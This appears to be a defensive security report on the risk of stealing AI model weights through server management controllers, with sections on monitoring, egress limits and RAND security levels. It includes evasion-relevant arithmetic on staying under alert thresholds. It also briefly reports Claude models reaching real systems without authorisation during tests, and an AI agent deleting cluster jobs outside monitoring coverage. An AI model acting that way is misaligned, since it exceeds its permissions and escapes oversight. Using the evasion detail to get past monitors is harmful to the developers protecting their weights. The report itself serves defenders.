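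Lava also tested controllers at a US company that rents out servers with GPUs, the chips most often used as AI accelerators. The test was done under the company's published policy and was not an attack. The researchers recovered the factory passwords of two controllers that were reachable from the internet. They stopped there and reported the problem the same day, and the company closed the exposure. The test shows that a business running AI hardware can make the same mistake as JungleSec's victims, but it isn't evidence about the leading developers' sites.

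### The AMI flaw that attackers exploited

On 25 June 2025, CISA (2025) added CVE-2024-54085 to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used in practice. The flaw is in AMI's MegaRAC firmware and lets an attacker bypass a baseboard management controller's login over the network. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says that the company disclosed the flaw in March 2025 and that it was the first flaw in this type of controller to be added to the catalogue. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the deadline for action.

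CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only when it has evidence of exploitation, so the listing is good evidence that someone used this one. But CISA did not publish who the attackers were, whom they targeted or what they did after getting in. The vulnerability database GCVE gives 80% confidence that exploitation succeeded, but its source is CISA's catalogue, so it does not independently confirm the exploitation. Its entry lists use in ransomware campaigns as unknown.

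An attacker who gets past the login could install an implant, destroy data or try to steal it. The public record does not show which of these happened, if any. Moore's timeline of known exploitation, presented in August 2026, lists no later case.

### The Supermicro allegations

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that Chinese agents had planted tiny chips on motherboards made by the US company Supermicro. According to the article, the chips were connected to the baseboard management controller, which would have let them reach both the network and the host. Bloomberg drew on 17 sources, according to SecurityWeek. An extract in HSToday cites an official who said the operation had affected almost 30 companies, and three senior Apple insiders who said the company had found malicious chips in 2015.

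The companies issued specific denials. Apple said it had never found malicious chips, hardware manipulation or deliberately planted vulnerabilities in any server. Amazon, in a statement published alongside Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack*, denied that its cloud business had known about malicious chips or worked with the FBI to investigate them. Supermicro (2018) said it had never found such chips and that no customer had reported any.

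The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had "no reason to doubt" the companies, according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*. HSToday reports that Bloomberg stood by its story and that neither the FBI nor the office of the US Director of National Intelligence would comment.

In February 2021 Bloomberg published a second report, which said that US officials had been investigating Supermicro for years. It said that in 2010 the Defense Department had found thousands of servers sending information about military networks to China, because of code hidden in the chips that controlled their start-up. Supermicro rejected these allegations too. If the report is accurate, firmware has been used to send data out of an organisation, but details of a network take up far less space than a large model.

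Nobody has publicly produced a tampered motherboard, a sample of the malicious code or a recording of its traffic. Apple stopped being a Supermicro customer in 2016 but gave unrelated reasons. Bloomberg's central claims rest largely on unnamed sources, and the companies concerned deny them.

The denials deserve considerable weight because they are detailed and a listed company that lied about this would risk serious legal trouble. The two agencies' statements are weaker evidence, since an agency can have no reason to doubt a company without having inspected its servers. Supply-chain tampering is technically possible, but defenders should not treat these allegations as an established precedent.

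### How much does the lack of a known case prove?

No theft of weights by this route is known, which makes it less likely that one has happened. How much less likely depends on the chance that such a theft would have become public. Suppose the initial estimate of the probability of a past theft was 5%. If 80% of such thefts would become public, hearing of none should reduce the estimate to about 1%. If only 10% would, it should fall only to about 4.5%. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

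The chance of discovery is probably low. Ransomware victims learn of an attack because the criminals tell them. iLOBleed destroyed data, and Amnpardaz called that a "blatant mistake" because it made discovery more likely. An attacker copying weights would want the servers to keep working normally and would have no reason to leave a message.

Skilled groups can also stay hidden for years on ordinary computers, where security companies look hardest. Axios reports that when Microsoft described PLATINUM's malware in 2016, the group had been using it for at least seven years. The group had also used another tool for at least seven years before the security company Kaspersky revealed it in 2019.

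Controllers are harder to inspect. Amnpardaz listed "the general lack of knowledge and tools for inspecting iLO" among the features that make iLO attractive to attackers. Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security* notes that Amnpardaz published checksums, short codes that identify the infected firmware. To use them, an operator needs a trustworthy copy of the firmware from each controller, but an infected controller might supply a false one. Many organisations may also have nobody assigned to check controllers.

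Even a discovered theft might stay secret, because a developer could fear for its reputation or a government could want to protect an investigation or its sources. CISA's listing of the AMI flaw shows that officials can know of an attack on controllers and release almost nothing about it.

On the other hand, there may have been few attempts. Models worth this much effort are recent, and only a small number of organisations hold the best ones. Most of the cases above date from before such models existed, so they show little about what attackers would do to get one. PLATINUM and JungleSec also controlled the host, from which an attacker can often send data more easily over the ordinary network.

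Stealing terabytes would also leave more evidence than PLATINUM's file transfers did, at least where an operator keeps network switch records. Stealing source code or a decryption key would add very little to the traffic in those records, so the absence of known cases is even weaker evidence that nobody has stolen these through a controller.

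## Does anyone watch what leaves a management network?

Operators can watch what leaves a management network, because everything a baseboard management controller sends out of its server has to cross a switch. There is little public evidence about how many do. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights of its Claude models, but it does not mention management networks in its published descriptions of these limits.

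To stop a transfer, the operator has to record the traffic, and a person or an automatic rule has to act on the record before the transfer finishes. A site whose switches can monitor traffic can still miss a theft if nobody set them to keep records or nobody reads the records.

### What equipment outside the server can record

| Source | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Switch port counters | Bytes sent and received through each port | Destination and content |
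| Flow records | Sender, recipient, size and time of each connection | Content, and traffic that avoids the devices producing the records |
| Mirrored packets | A full copy of the traffic, which the switch sends to an analysis machine | The meaning of encrypted content |
| Firewall logs | Connections that the firewall allowed or blocked | Traffic that takes another route, and allowed connections if the firewall logs only blocked ones |
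| Address lookups | Names of the outside servers that a device tried to find | Connections made directly to a numerical address |

Port counters are the easiest traffic data to collect. A monitoring system reads each counter every few minutes and subtracts the previous reading. At 70 Mbps, the speed Intel measured over NC-SI, a controller would add about 2.6 gigabytes to the counter in five minutes. The rapid IPMI exchange in Intel's tests would add about 2 megabytes.

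Some older counters are 32 bits long and return to zero after 4.3 gigabytes. At 70 Mbps, that happens about every eight minutes. A system that read such a counter once an hour would record 1.4 gigabytes when the controller had sent 31.5. Newer 64-bit counters don't have this problem, but the monitoring system has to be set to read them.

Flow records also show the destination, which matters more than the volume if a controller has no reason to contact anything outside the site. Routers usually report a long connection in instalments, so a day-long transfer may appear as dozens or hundreds of small entries that someone has to add up. If only the routers produce flow records, the records miss traffic between machines on the same local network. A controller could then pass weights to a gateway machine on its own network without creating a flow record, though the counters on both switch ports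 would still rise.

Many switches examine only a sample of packets, such as one in 1,000, to save work. Sampling barely makes large transfers harder to detect. Ten gigabytes takes about 7 million packets, so the switch would sample about 7,000 of them, enough to estimate the total to within about 2.5%. But the switch would have a 99.9% chance of missing a decryption key that fits in one packet.

Mirroring every packet is expensive on a production network, where a server sending 10 Gbps produces 108 terabytes a day. Management traffic is much lighter, so an operator could keep much more of it. A hundred controllers sending continuously at the rate in Intel's IPMI test would produce about 65 gigabytes a day, and a week of that would fit on an ordinary drive.

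If firewall logs show that a controller was blocked from reaching an unfamiliar outside address, that is a good reason to inspect the controller, because a healthy one should rarely try. A firewall may not log an allowed connection until it closes, which could be days after a large transfer began.

Logs from the server that assigns IP addresses can also help. *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) reports that after a configuration reset or a checksum error, a controller on a shared port can request an address on whichever network the port connects to. Moore told the DEF CON audience that this kind of mistake is the usual reason controllers end up on the internet. The address server logs the request, so an operator who compared new entries with an inventory could find the misplaced controller quickly.

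All these records are more trustworthy than the controller's own, but an attacker could still tamper with them. Administrators often manage the switches over the same network as the controllers, and an attacker who took over a switch might alter its counters or stop it from sending flow records. Copying the records promptly to a separate system limits the damage, and a switch that suddenly stops reporting deserves attention.

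### What encryption hides

Encryption would prevent a tool that scans outgoing traffic for weight files from detecting them. Encrypted traffic would not look suspicious either, because administrators normally manage controllers through Redfish over encrypted web connections.

The volume, destination and timing of traffic remain visible and can be enough to raise an alarm. If a controller that normally sends 150 megabytes a day to one monitoring server sends 200 gigabytes to an address it has never contacted, the operator has grounds to cut the connection before investigating.

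The destination can be misleading, however, because it may be an on-site gateway or a cloud storage service that the company also uses for legitimate work. Flow records from the controller's switch show only the first machine that receives the data. To trace the data beyond a gateway, an analyst would have to match the gateway's incoming and outgoing traffic, which is harder if the gateway stores the data for several days before sending it on.

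### What counts as normal traffic?

Management traffic should be easier to model than the traffic of an office or a public website, because most of it comes from machines that send the same queries at fixed intervals and receive short replies. The exceptions are mainly maintenance jobs. Many of those send data to the controller, while a theft sends data from it, so measuring the two directions separately makes it easier to tell them apart.

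The table gives illustrative volumes for one server. The health monitoring figure assumes 200 sensors, which the monitoring system reads every minute at 500 bytes per reading.

| Event | Data sent to the controller | Data sent from the controller |
|---|---|---|
| A day of health monitoring | Small | 144 MB |
| A day of log collection | Small | 10 MB |
| Collecting diagnostic files after a crash | Small | 100 MB |
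| Firmware update | 32 MB | About 1 MB |
| Installing an operating system from a remote disk | 5 GB | About 110 MB |
| One hour of remote console at 10 Mbps | Small | 4.5 GB |

Installing from a remote disk looks suspicious on a graph of total traffic, but the controller sends little more than acknowledgements. Remote consoles are the main difficulty because the controller sends the video. Intel found that remote consoles used much less than 10 Mbps, so the figure in the table is deliberately high.

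The controller's own crash dump can't be much larger than its memory, but a full dump of the host's memory could run to terabytes, and transferring it would look just like stealing weights. Sites normally write host dumps to the server's own disk or send them over the production network. A site that sent them through the controller would lose much of the advantage of a quiet management network.

### Setting a daily threshold

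An operator could raise an alert whenever a controller sends more than 1 gigabyte in a day. On the assumptions above, a routine day produces about 154 megabytes, and a day that also included a crash, a firmware update and a new operating system would produce about 365 megabytes. Even Intel's IPMI test, running all day without a break, would send only about 650 megabytes, which is still below the limit.

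A console session at 10 Mbps would cross the threshold in about 11 minutes on an otherwise normal day. The operator could check the alert against the login records on the gateway that administrators use. The controller also keeps login records, but an attacker who controls it could add a fake session to them to explain the traffic.

A theft at 70 Mbps would cross the threshold in less than two minutes, but the alert would come only when the system next adds up the traffic. If it does that only at midnight, the controller could send 756 gigabytes in a full day, about half the size of Kimi K3's published files. With hourly checks, the loss would be about 32 gigabytes. A controller that could fill a gigabit port could send an entire 4-terabyte model between daily checks, but only about 450 gigabytes between hourly ones.

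An attacker using one controller would need at least 1,000 days to send a terabyte while staying under the threshold. But in the largest NVIDIA design described earlier, which has more than 18,000 server trays, each tray's controller could add 800 megabytes a day to its routine traffic without causing an alert. An attacker who controlled all of them could send more than 14 terabytes a day.

The total traffic leaving the site is a better measure than the controllers' total traffic inside it, which might not reveal a theft at once because 18,000 controllers would legitimately send about 2.8 terabytes a day to the monitoring servers. If those servers are on the premises, almost none of that routine traffic needs to leave. An operator could therefore set a second threshold, for example 10 gigabytes a day, for all traffic from the management network to outside addresses. Sending out 4 terabytes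 at that rate would take more than a year, no matter how many controllers took part. The count has to include the gateway machines, or an attacker could send the data out under a gateway's address.

Source code and decryption keys would still fit under both thresholds.

### Who responds to an alert?

False alarms that are rare on any one controller can be frequent across a large site. If one controller in 1,000 crossed the threshold for an innocent reason each day, a site with 18,000 controllers would get 18 false alerts daily. At 20 minutes each, they would take six hours of an analyst's time. After months without a real theft, the analyst might start closing alerts unread, or the operator might raise the threshold until the alerts stopped.

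Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Claude Code, an AI coding tool, gives an idea of how much work alerts create. According to its February 2026 Risk Report, an AI supervisor flagged about 10,000 items a week. Another model removed common false positives, a summarising tool condensed the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. People may therefore read in full only a small share of what a monitoring system flags. The operator of a management network should be able to manage with fewer alerts per machine, because an unusual volume of traffic is easier to define than misbehaviour by AI models.

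The network can automatically block traffic above a set rate, or cut a connection that exceeds a daily data limit, without waiting for someone to read an alert. A mistaken block also does less harm on the management network than on a production network. Customers would not notice if one controller lost its connection for an hour, although an administrator in the middle of a repair would.

### Evidence from operators

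No public survey appears to show what proportion of operators record their controllers' traffic, or how many review the records. There also seems to be no published test of how reliably monitoring would detect bulk theft on a working management network. The thresholds above therefore rest on arithmetic and a few measurements, with no field results to check them against.

Internet scans give indirect evidence. Kerner reports that Moore's research found roughly 51,000 devices responding to IPMI, of which 23,000 to 25,000 returned a password hash, a scrambled password that an attacker can try to crack, without requiring a login. *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026) reports that a separate study by Lava found a higher number, more than 36,000 controllers with the same weakness. Automated scanners constantly probe public addresses, so an owner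 who reviewed an exposed controller's traffic should soon see strangers contacting it. The number of controllers still exposed suggests that many owners don't review this traffic.

Internet scans are weak evidence about the organisations that matter here. They cover everyone from hobbyists to large companies, and some of the devices may be honeypots. An owner might also know about the exposure and tolerate it. More importantly, a company that keeps its controllers off the internet doesn't appear in the scans at all, whether it monitors them carefully or ignores them.

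Security companies describe the problem more strongly, and they sell products to fix it. In Eclypsium's podcast *Securing the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2025), one of the company's employees argues that a less mature data centre wouldn't notice an altered copy of OpenBMC because it has no tools for checking. The employee also says that outsiders can't verify the firmware running on any of the main controllers. But an operator who couldn't inspect the firmware could still count the traffic. runZero advises customers who can't fully isolate their controllers to monitor the remaining management routes, but doesn't say how many already do.

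Accounts of real intrusions also give little evidence that anyone monitors management networks. Neither Amnpardaz, writing about iLOBleed, nor Microsoft, writing about PLATINUM, credits the discovery to such monitoring.

A different kind of incident shows that organisations that take security seriously can miss an outside connection. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. A third party ran the test environment, and a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet, although the models had been told it was not. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company investigated after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. Anthropic said it had been relying largely on the configuration of the environment and had generally reviewed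 only a sample of test transcripts.

This failure could easily occur on a management network, although no controller was involved and the models weren't stealing weights. People believed that a system had no route out, and the records that could have shown they were wrong got too little attention. Anthropic's response included isolation checks before each test and monitoring that can stop a run in progress.

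Gaps in monitoring can also leave no record to review. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of the company's second such report, describes an AI agent that deleted many jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company's logging and automated monitoring didn't cover the employee who started the agent, and staff found out only because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but can't confirm it without a record. Copying weights deletes nothing, so staff might never discover a similar gap on a management network.

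### What AI developers say about limiting egress

Anthropic (2023) first set out its safety commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The security plans it published alongside an October 2024 revision included central storage of security logs, automated alerts for access to important assets, and fake model weights as bait for intruders, but no limit on outgoing data.

By May 2025 Anthropic had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments where weights are kept, according to its report on the protections for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described most of its other new measures as established good practice but called these controls more unusual and experimental. The reasoning behind them is the same as for the thresholds above.

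The controls are meant to slow any transfer by limiting its rate, and unusual bandwidth use can prompt security systems to block the traffic. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic said it expected the limits would eventually be low enough to make undetected theft of the weights very difficult, even for an attacker who had already compromised much of its systems. To set the limits, the company also had to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. An operator might learn just as much by doing this on a management network, since having to justify the traffic would reveal a forgotten update service or backup link.

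Anthropic has not published the limits. Its February 2026 Risk Report put egress controls first in a list of ten notable security measures, but said only that they make the theft of multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. The list also included separating networks by sensitivity and monitoring centrally for anomalies. The report also described automatic tests that try to send traffic between machines that should not be able to communicate, in order to find broken rules before an attacker does.

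The August 2026 report lists the same ten measures, according to ai.rud.is, but Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them and didn't say which six. The egress limits may be among them. Anthropic has good reason to withhold such details, since a thief who knew the limit could send data slowly enough to stay under it.

At the end of August, Anthropic added that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. That is a stronger measure than a rate limit, but whether it covers controllers depends on where the traffic is blocked. A firewall at the edge of the site would stop a controller from sending data out, provided the management network had no other exit, but rules in the servers' operating systems would not affect it. The company also said it had expanded "host-level observability", which should help catch a program reading the weights but would not show what a controller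 sent.

None of these descriptions mentions management networks or baseboard management controllers, so the public record doesn't show whether Anthropic monitors them. "Secure computing environments" could include the management network, and a company that monitored it closely might prefer not to say so.

Anthropic has been more open about which attackers it expects to stop. Its 2025 report excluded state hackers who target the company specifically, and its February 2026 report said that defending against states with previously unknown exploits would require more investment than the company had made. In August, Anthropic said that no leading AI developer could currently stop such attackers, according to ai.rud.is. A patient state is the attacker most likely to use a route through the controllers, so even if the egress limits apply there, Anthropic doesn't claim they would be enough.

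In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic set a target of January 2027 for an "eyes on everything" state, with central records of all its critical AI development work and AI systems that search them for threats. The 2025 report had suggested that weights might eventually have to move to networks with no outside connection. By May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, so for now it is relying on limits and monitoring.

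OpenAI said in 2024 that its research environment allowed outgoing traffic only to approved internet destinations. This filter would stop a controller from contacting an attacker's server directly, but only if the controller's traffic passed through it. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set overall security levels for models with dangerous capabilities and left the choice of network controls open. Neither description shows that anyone monitors the controllers.

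Part of the answer may lie with other companies. Anthropic offers its models both directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A company that rents servers from a cloud provider does not usually run the servers' controllers or see the provider's management network, so it can't count that traffic itself. In its 2025 report, Anthropic required such partners to have equivalent security controls. Its examples included audit logs, logical separation and penetration tests, but not egress limits. In its August 2026 report, as ai.rud.is summarises it, Anthropic acknowledges that new computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security is not equally mature.

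## Which defences would close or expose this route, and what do they cost?

The least burdensome way to close this route is to block every outgoing connection from the controllers except those to a few named machines. This can work even if an attacker has taken over a controller and found a way to copy weights to it. Other defences make the controller harder to take over, cut its links to the host, or slow the transfer. Most of them make repairs slower or give administrators more work.

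### Protecting the controller itself

Moore ranks turning off IPMI first among the controls that operators can apply themselves. Managing servers through Redfish alone avoids most of the weaknesses Moore describes. But Redfish and the controllers' web pages have their own flaws, including at least one that attackers can exploit without logging in, so Moore also suggests limiting which addresses can reach them.

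Every controller should also have its own username and password. Updating the firmware is no substitute. Moore found 694 HPE controllers still using their factory passwords, and 269 of them were running the last firmware that HPE released for iLO 4.

Signed firmware protects against implants such as iLOBleed. The manufacturer digitally signs each release, and the controller installs or starts only firmware with a valid signature. A hardware root of trust, which is a chip or code fixed permanently in a chip, makes this check harder to bypass. It verifies the first piece of firmware before the controller runs it, and each piece then verifies the next.

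A signature shows who made the firmware, but not whether it has flaws. An attacker who exploits a flaw in genuine firmware can run code in the controller's memory until the next restart, which may be long enough to send a whole model. Old releases have valid signatures too, so the controller must also block downgrades.

Some products check their firmware or settings files badly. Moore found one that relied on a checksum, which an attacker can recalculate after changing the file. Another kept the key for checking signatures in a file that an attacker could replace. A buyer therefore needs evidence that someone has tested the check, since a product sold with "signed firmware" on its specification sheet could still have a weak one.

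Separating controllers from one another limits the damage if one of these protections fails. Moore recommends giving each device its own VLAN where the network allows it. A large site would run out of ordinary VLAN numbers, because there are only 4,094 of them and NVIDIA's largest design has more than 18,000 server trays. Many switches offer port isolation instead, which lets each controller reach the gateway but not its neighbours.

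Neither method protects against an attacker who takes over the machine that manages all the controllers, because that machine has to be able to reach them all.

### Cutting the links to the host

Encryption and the IOMMU limit what a controller can read directly. An operator can also disable the interface that the host uses to send IPMI commands to the controller, which makes it harder for software on the host to take over the controller or pass it data.

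On OpenBMC, this interface does not require a login. According to Moore, anyone with full control of the host's operating system has administrator rights on the controller and can create accounts or replace the firmware. OpenBMC has a filter that accepts only approved commands, but operators have to switch it on. Companies that rent out whole servers disable the interface because their customers control the host.

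Moore also recommends blocking the drivers that the host uses to communicate with the controller, but an attacker with full control of the host could load them again. Disabling the interface on the controller is a stronger protection, though an attacker who controls both computers could reverse that too. The virtual USB devices and the internal network link have to be disabled separately.

The main drawback is inconvenience. Administrators often use the host to update the controller, read its sensors or recover a lost password. Without the interface, they have to do this over the management network, which makes them more dependent on that network.

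### Capping the rate

Most managed switches can limit how fast a port sends or receives data, and drop packets above the limit. At 70 Mbps, a controller could send a 4-terabyte model in 5.3 days. With a limit of 1 Mbps, it would need 370 days, by which time the model would probably be out of date.

Like an alert threshold, the limit has to apply to the total management traffic leaving the site. If the operator only capped each controller's port at 1 Mbps, an attacker using 100 controllers could still steal the weights in 3.7 days.

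The limit would not disrupt routine monitoring if the monitoring servers were on site. It would slow remote consoles used from off site, so the operator could raise it to 10 Mbps for an hour when two people approved. An attacker could send only a few gigabytes in that time.

The cap must also cover every exit, because a gateway with a second connection to the production network could send data through it at full speed. An attacker who took over the switch could remove a limit set in software, so the most demanding security proposals call for limits built into hardware.

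### Closing the exits

A firewall at the edge of the management network can block all connections that the controllers start, except those to named machines such as the monitoring server, the log server and an internal store of firmware updates. Administrators can still connect to a controller from the gateway, because the firewall lets the controller's replies through.

An attacker must then take over one of the named machines or find an exit that bypasses the firewall. The list should therefore be short, and none of the machines on it should forward the controllers' traffic to the internet. Backup links need the same rules as the main connection.

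Dedicated ports help by keeping the controller off the server's own route to the outside. Moore ranks them last on a list of six, though the ranking covers attacks on controllers in general, not the theft of large files specifically. Dell recommends an isolated management network that is never exposed to the internet, with VLANs to separate the controller's traffic if it must share the host's port. Because software can switch some controllers back to a shared port, the operator should also set the server's switch port to reject traffic from the controller's address.

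An operator replacing shared ports must pay for a cable and a switch port for every server. For 18,000 servers, that would mean 375 extra switches with 48 ports each. Sites that follow NVIDIA's designs already have these cables and switches. Writing the firewall rules costs much less, although someone has to find out which connections the site needs.

Rules can also contain mistakes, so the operator should test them by trying to send harmless data out from the management network. A test program on the host would check only the host's route, so it could report that a server was isolated while its controller still had internet access.

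### Keeping the controller off general networks

A server maker could connect a server's management controller only to a small management device in the same rack. That device would accept a short list of commands, such as restarting the server or reading a temperature, and block all other traffic. If the connection were a slow serial line, sending even a terabyte over it would take years. Administrators would lose the graphical console and virtual disks, and the rack device would also need protection.

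Each of Amazon's Nitro servers has a controller card that waits for commands from the cloud's management systems and does not start connections to them itself. An unexpected outgoing connection would therefore be a sign of a fault or an attack.

Cloudflare, which runs servers in more than 270 cities, has kept its management networks but restricted them. Chamorro and Weekly say that each network is accessible only within its own data centre and that administrators must go through gateway machines. Cloudflare also disables the controllers' default accounts and logs their logins, restarts and firmware changes. Its published list of logs does not include the volume or destination of the controllers' traffic.

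### What the official guidance covers

In their June 2023 guidance, the NSA and CISA recommend stronger credentials, regular firmware updates and a separate network for controllers, all of which they say organisations often overlook. They also recommend restricting the controllers' internet access to what updates and administration require. Following this advice strictly would close the most direct exit. The monitoring they recommend is mainly for unexpected firmware changes, so it could reveal an implant but would not show how much data a controller was sending.

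The same month, CISA issued *BOD 23-02*, a compulsory order to US federal civilian agencies that covers interfaces administrators use to manage devices over a network. When an agency discovers one of these interfaces on the public internet, it has 14 days to take it off the internet or put a separate access check in front of it. FedRAMP (2023), the US government's security programme for cloud services, says that such directives also require action from certain cloud providers. The order does not apply to AI developers in general.

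BOD 23-02 covers connections to a controller from outside, so an agency could comply with it and still let its controllers send data out.

| Document | Isolation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| NSA and CISA guidance, 2023 | Separate network and restricted internet access | Firmware changes |
| BOD 23-02, 2023 | No unprotected access from the internet | No requirement to monitor outgoing traffic |
| Dell's recommendations | Separate network, never exposed to the internet | None |
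| Foundation for American Innovation's analysis | Separate network, treated as highly privileged | "Where possible" |

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends classing the management network as Tier 0, the category for systems that can control everything else, and vetting the companies that supply firmware.

The most recent general guidance on controllers in Moore's August 2026 history of official action dates from June 2023. The main later step is CISA's 2025 listing of the AMI flaw, which required federal agencies to deal with that one vulnerability but did not change how they should design or monitor management networks.

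### RAND's security levels

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and set out five levels of security for model weights, each meant to stop a more capable attacker. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. The table gives examples of what RAND recommends for outgoing data and hardware.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Outgoing data | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Commercial network security products | Modern devices with a root of trust |
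| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Encrypted transfers of weights | Security updates on production systems within 21 days, including firmware |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Limits on some ways of accessing weights, such as 1% of their size a year | Critical updates on production systems within seven days |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on all connections, such as 5% of the weights' size a year | Source-code audits of all hardware |
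| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated network, with no more than 50 GB leaving each month | Made in-house or thoroughly vetted, with formal verification of key parts |

SL4 is the first level that would directly block the route through the controllers, because its limit covers every network connection out of the protected area. For a 4-terabyte model, the limit of 5% a year is 200 gigabytes, or an average of about 0.05 Mbps. At that rate, sending the whole model would take 20 years. An ordinary cable would not be slow enough to enforce this limit, because even the slowest common type of Ethernet runs at 10 Mbps.

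RAND advises calculating limits on the assumption that the attacker will take a 4-bit copy, which for this model would be 1 terabyte and would take five years to steal. It also suggests treating the model as at least ten times smaller than it is, to allow for further reductions in size. That would reduce the yearly allowance to 20 gigabytes or less.

The SL4 limit on network connections still applies at SL5. SL5 adds a limit of 50 gigabytes a month, or 600 gigabytes a year, which looks looser for a model of this size but also covers drives and documents that people carry out. Several people have to approve each removal.

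Some of RAND's experts thought limiting output was extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The objection about legitimate use is strongest for systems that serve customers. Under a limit of 200 gigabytes a year, a protected installation could send all its users combined only about 1,000 words of uncompressed text per second. A management network serves no customers, so an operator could impose a strict limit there with much less disruption.

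The hardware requirements would be harder to meet. RAND identifies network cards and accelerators as particularly large gaps in source-code auditing. A full audit would also need to cover the controllers' firmware, much of which is proprietary. OpenBMC makes the job easier, but manufacturers often add their own code to it.

SL4 also includes regular tests of whether data can leave the protected area. RAND recommends running software there that repeatedly tries to contact an outside address, and having a team look for less obvious exits.

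### Newer work on SL5

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. It published its first draft standard in March 2026. The acknowledgements include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, who may not endorse all of the draft.

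*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network with no outside connections. Within it, the weights would stay in smaller isolated areas called Weight Enclaves. Hardware would limit the data leaving each enclave to a rate too low to steal a model, even if nobody noticed the attempt. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives.

The draft does not set the limit, which would depend on the model's size and the attackers the developer expects. The approach also assumes that the model is much larger than the results that need to leave the enclave, so it would protect a multi-terabyte model better than a small one.

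The standard would also require accelerators to block the host from reading their memory and to decrypt data only inside the chip. A controller that could read host memory would then find only encrypted weights. But Thiergart and colleagues say that current commercial accelerators do not fully meet these requirements, and that chip makers need years to add such features.

The draft does not mention baseboard management controllers. Its detailed rules on firmware and secure start-up are for accelerators, and it leaves other components to existing government frameworks. An operator would therefore have to ensure that the limit on the enclave also covered the controllers. If the management network ran out of the enclave on a separate cable with no limit, a compromised controller could bypass the main protection against theft.

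*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes a national effort to reach the top security level. Blocking and limiting management traffic is a much smaller project that a developer can do on its own without waiting for new chips.

### What the defences cost

Repairs take longer when administrators have to go through a gateway, request approval or travel to the site. The delay matters less for a single server if the operator has spares, but much more in a site-wide outage, when the gateway or login system may have failed too. During Facebook's 2021 outage, strict security delayed engineers even after they reached the building.

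An operator can reduce this risk by keeping on site a gateway and a set of login credentials that work without the main network. This protects access during an outage without adding another internet connection, but staff have to be able to reach the site. At SL5, RAND would not allow staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in an emergency.

Manufacturers may be less able to help if a controller has no internet access. It cannot report faults to its maker or download updates, so staff have to export diagnostic files and import firmware themselves. Some suppliers also restrict what customers can change. Progress, which sells LoadMaster, a device that distributes traffic among servers, warns in *Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Best Practices (Hardware Only)* that changing any controller setting other than the login details may invalidate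 the warranty. An operator has the most bargaining power before buying, so that is the best time to settle such restrictions.

Using hardware from several manufacturers adds more work, because they use different names for their settings, protect them with different permissions and release fixes at different times. When Cloudflare learned of flaws in its controllers, it found that only some of one manufacturer's firmware versions were vulnerable. It then had to test and install a fix, and check with its other manufacturers. Cloudflare chose OpenBMC partly so that it could build and patch the firmware itself, but a company that does this must also maintain it.

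Network controls avoid much of this work because they don't depend on the make of the controller. One firewall rule can cover Dell, HPE and Supermicro machines, including old ones that will never get another firmware update. An operator with limited time would do best to start with network controls, then replace or update the controllers as it renews its servers.
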